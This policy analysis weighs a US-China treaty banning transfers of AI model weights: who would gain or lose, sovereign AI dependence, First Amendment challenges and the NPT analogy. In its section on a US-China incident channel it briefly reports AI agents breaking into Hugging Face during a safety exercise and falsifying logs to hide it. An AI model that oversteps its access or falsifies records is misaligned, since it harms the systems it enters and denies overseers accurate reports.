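At least the United States and China would have to agree to a ban on weight transfers, and neither government had publicly proposed one by early December 2026. Whether they agreed would depend largely on what each got in return. Other countries, developers and researchers would have less say, but they could make a ban much harder to agree on or enforce.

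| Group | Likely gain | Likely loss | Terms it would probably want |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fewer free rivals to its closed models | Freedom to share models with allies | Chip controls stay outside the deal |
| China | Limits on American transfers to allies | Its main way of winning foreign users | More chips or rented computing, and a threshold that restricts both powers |
| States without frontier laboratories | Some protection from misuse | Models they can keep and run themselves | Guaranteed hosted access and a part in testing |
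| Closed-model companies | Less competition from free models | Some foreign deployments and company sales | No limits on hosted access |
| Open-weight developers | Very little | Their method of distribution | A high threshold and quick tests |
| Security researchers | More time to fix flaws | Models they can take apart | Access to covered weights for defensive work |

### A trade between Washington and Beijing

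The best American models are closed, so their developers would lose little from a ban on publication, which would also remove free Chinese competitors. But the US government's AI Action Plan endorses open models, as Loke and Casper note in The Wire China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open-weight models at home would let other countries take the lead. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* warns that blocking legitimate foreign customers sends them to competitors. Both arguments are much weaker against a treaty that also binds China, because customers would have fewer alternative suppliers.

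A transfer ban would not address what some Americans fear most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. The model amendment would allow this, since the weights would never leave China or come under foreign control.

China has more to lose from a transfer ban. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on them, according to the National Law Review.

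Beijing has nevertheless become more cautious. On 17 July President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai conference to encourage open source, but he also called for monitoring and emergency response systems. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring publication, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot still published Kimi K3 later that month. US and British evaluators found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

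Cheung and Wang expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones within the country. China would then have its own transfer ban on the most sensitive models, and a treaty would mainly require it to make that ban binding and admit inspectors. It might still prefer a licence it could grant to friendly states and refuse to others. The Indian Express article *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* presents the October draft as a source of leverage as well as a safety measure, partly because the draft covers chip designs and other technologies with commercial value.

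Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, so it would probably want chips or rented computing in exchange for giving up publication of model weights. That would be a large concession for Washington. President Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). More chips would also help Chinese developers train their own equivalents of the models that the ban kept from them. Washington could more easily accept a deal without chips, but Beijing would have little reason to sign it unless it already wanted to keep the same models at home.

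### Countries that build on other people's models

Many governments without a frontier developer rely on published weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of the 50 language-model projects, 40 disclose their approach. Of those 40, 17 started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and four did both, so 23 depended at least partly on someone else's weights.

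The dependence can be hard to see. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received money from Japan's national AI programme, was the country's largest model when it came out in March. Its configuration files showed that its developers had started from DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen.

The US letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June made hosted access look less dependable. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron of France warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. He said this would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that build on their products. In India, Mint concluded that Washington was now treating models themselves as strategic assets. In Axios' *China's AI progress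 strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former US official, said he expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result.

China has published its own draft controls. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks that losing Chinese open models could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than it would hurt the Chinese AI industry. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS says the draft may mark a turn away from Beijing's long support for such models, which would affect countries that want control over their own AI.

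An essay in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised Chinese equipment in Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is only partly fair, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model. But the model soon falls behind newer ones, and a country that has built its services on Qwen will want the next version.

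### Developers and security researchers

A publication ban would help closed-model companies by removing cheaper rivals, whatever their motives for supporting it. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights and regards harmless open models as a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says testing would have to include China to be effective. His proposal is fairly close to the screening procedure proposed above, although a model that failed might face restrictions other than a transfer ban.

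Closed-model companies also want warning before a government restricts them. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the June letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A treaty that excluded hosted access from its definition of a transfer would make such a letter harder to justify but would not prevent one.

Open-weight developers would give up much more. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies have sacrificed revenue to publish their models and gained trust and users around the world. They could sell hosted access instead, but customers who chose open models for independence might not buy it. American companies would object too. In July many technology companies signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),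 which compares open models to the open-source software behind most of the internet. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since people who download models need chips to run them.

More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a separate letter about the Fable shutdown, agreeing with Anthropic that other models already had the ability that worried the government. Security researchers would probably judge a transfer ban the same way, by whether it kept defenders from using something attackers already had. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests giving vetted researchers every component of a high-risk model. The amendment is stricter, since even approved evaluators could not take a copy away.

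### Holders and non-holders

Under the NPT, the states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promised to pursue disarmament talks. Many of those states feel that the five nuclear powers have not kept their promises. A weight treaty would create a similar division, with most of the covered models in two countries.

A transfer ban alone would be less unequal, because any country would still be allowed to train its own model, though in practice few could. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to the National Law Review. If the ban were part of a treaty that also capped training, as the model amendment assumes, even a country with enough chips could not catch up.

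The usual reply is to guarantee the other states hosted access, much as the NPT promises access to reactors. After June, a promise alone would not convince many of them. A government can cut off a hosted model within hours, and it will be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when users need the service most. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which could leave more foreign users dependent on servers in the US.

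A stronger guarantee would let a party accept weights of similar ability from another supplier if a government cuts that party off from a covered model for more than 30 days without the technical body's approval. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, so its shutdown would not have triggered this clause, but the longer restriction on Mythos 5 would have. This clause might discourage shutdowns, but it would also weaken the ban because the replacement weights could leak. The treaty should therefore require the recipient to meet the security standard before receiving them.

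Shared evaluation is another possible concession. Testers from Brazil or India could help decide which models are too dangerous to transfer, and their governments would get early warning of new threats. Washington would have to allow them to take part. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as uncertain whether the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

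### Openness and delayed release

Open weights let researchers examine a model, small companies compete and countries run AI on their own machines. Just Security's article questions how much these benefits depend on publishing the strongest models. It notes that developers had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama series, but argues that openness helps more with adapting models than with advancing the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on each model's assessed risk and demonstrated safety.

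The model behind Rakuten AI 3.0 shows what a threshold might cost. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

> 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek V3 would have exceeded both limits in the screening clause proposed above (10^24 FLOP and 500 billion parameters). If it had passed its tests, screening could still have delayed its release by up to 60 days. Rakuten released its own model about 15 months after DeepSeek V3 came out, so the delay would hardly have mattered to Rakuten. It would matter more to DeepSeek, which competes with models that improve every few months.

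The release of a model that fails could be delayed until defences catch up, as suggested earlier for cyberattacks, but this works less well for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defences would take years to build. A fixed 12-month delay could be far too short for such a model, so its release date should depend on evidence about defences.

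### Would a ban violate free speech?

American developers could challenge a publication ban under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Ratifying a treaty would not prevent that challenge, because the Supreme Court has said since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

The best-known precedent dates from the 1990s, when the State Department refused a Berkeley doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein, a licence to publish his encryption program's source code or the paper describing it. A federal appeals panel ruled that his code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion, and the government settled, but appeals courts applied similar reasoning in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). If weights also counted as speech, requiring permission to publish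 them could be a prior restraint, which US courts presume unconstitutional.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights are different because people do not use them to communicate. Even a skilled engineer cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them, and their main use is to make a computer run a model. Some researchers do study weights to learn how models work, but Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr's answer to a similar point about code, which is that handing over a padlock is not an act of speech even though examining one is the best way to learn how it works.

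Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. People may have a right to use a model, though hosted access would usually satisfy it. Someone might also publish weights as a political protest, in which case the government would need an important reason unrelated to speech and a restriction no broader than necessary. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by writers who disagreed about the merits of the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, calls the free-speech case against the bill "quite weak".

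The government could win even if courts treated weights as speech. In *Corley*, the court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. However, that order followed a trial about one program, whereas a treaty would ban transfers of every covered model in advance. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

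Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. American law already has a model for these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that courts must review their decisions promptly. Licensing rules for speech also need clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike.

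The screening clause has a 60-day deadline, but under the approach suggested earlier, the developer would have to prove that its model is safe. If the technical body refused to clear a model, US law could give the government 14 days to ask a court to block publication, and require the government to prove that the model is dangerous. The weights would stay private until the court ruled, so the court would need a short deadline too.

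If the developer won, the United States would have to allow the release and break the treaty. The Senate could prevent the breach with a reservation that the treaty requires nothing the Constitution forbids, as it has with other treaties. China would then have to accept that an American developer might escape the ban in court while a Chinese one probably could not.

### Is the nuclear treaty the right model?

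The same AI model can translate medical records, write software and plan a cyberattack, whereas a warhead has one purpose. Weights are also easy to copy and mostly privately held. These differences make a ban on all advanced models very hard to justify.

They are less damaging to a narrow ban. The NPT does not forbid nuclear technology in general, and many countries without nuclear weapons run reactors under inspection. A weight treaty could likewise cover only models that fail a test for listed dangerous abilities. But inspectors can tell uranium for a power station from uranium for most weapons because it needs much less enrichment. An AI model's ability to find and fix a software flaw is close to its ability to exploit it, and both are in the same file.

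Loke and Casper argue that open-weight models suit US-Chinese cooperation unusually well. Researchers anywhere can download the weights and check whether they meet a standard, without needing trust or special inspection equipment. Both countries also have an interest in avoiding an accident that turns the public against open models. Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group, which could later develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models.

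Their argument supports standards for published models better than it supports a ban on transfers, because a model that anyone can test can no longer be recalled. But violations of a publication ban would at least be visible, so the two governments could start by banning publication and extend the ban to private transfers once they had agreed on inspections. A government that feared its rival's army more than it feared criminals would find the first step disappointing, though.

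### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to Loke and Casper, US media reported that the planned topics included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, but neither government confirmed this. The talks became more formal in September, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

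The two sides also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In a recent incident, in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. The channel could eventually carry the reports of stolen weights that the model amendment would require, but neither government has announced that it will be used this way.

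On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest either government has come to the technical work a transfer ban would need. Agreed tests would help even without a treaty, since both governments already restrict models under national law.

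Six days later, the US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented computing, which Beijing opposed. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

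The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. He did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would start, and none of the announcements since September mentions model weights. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
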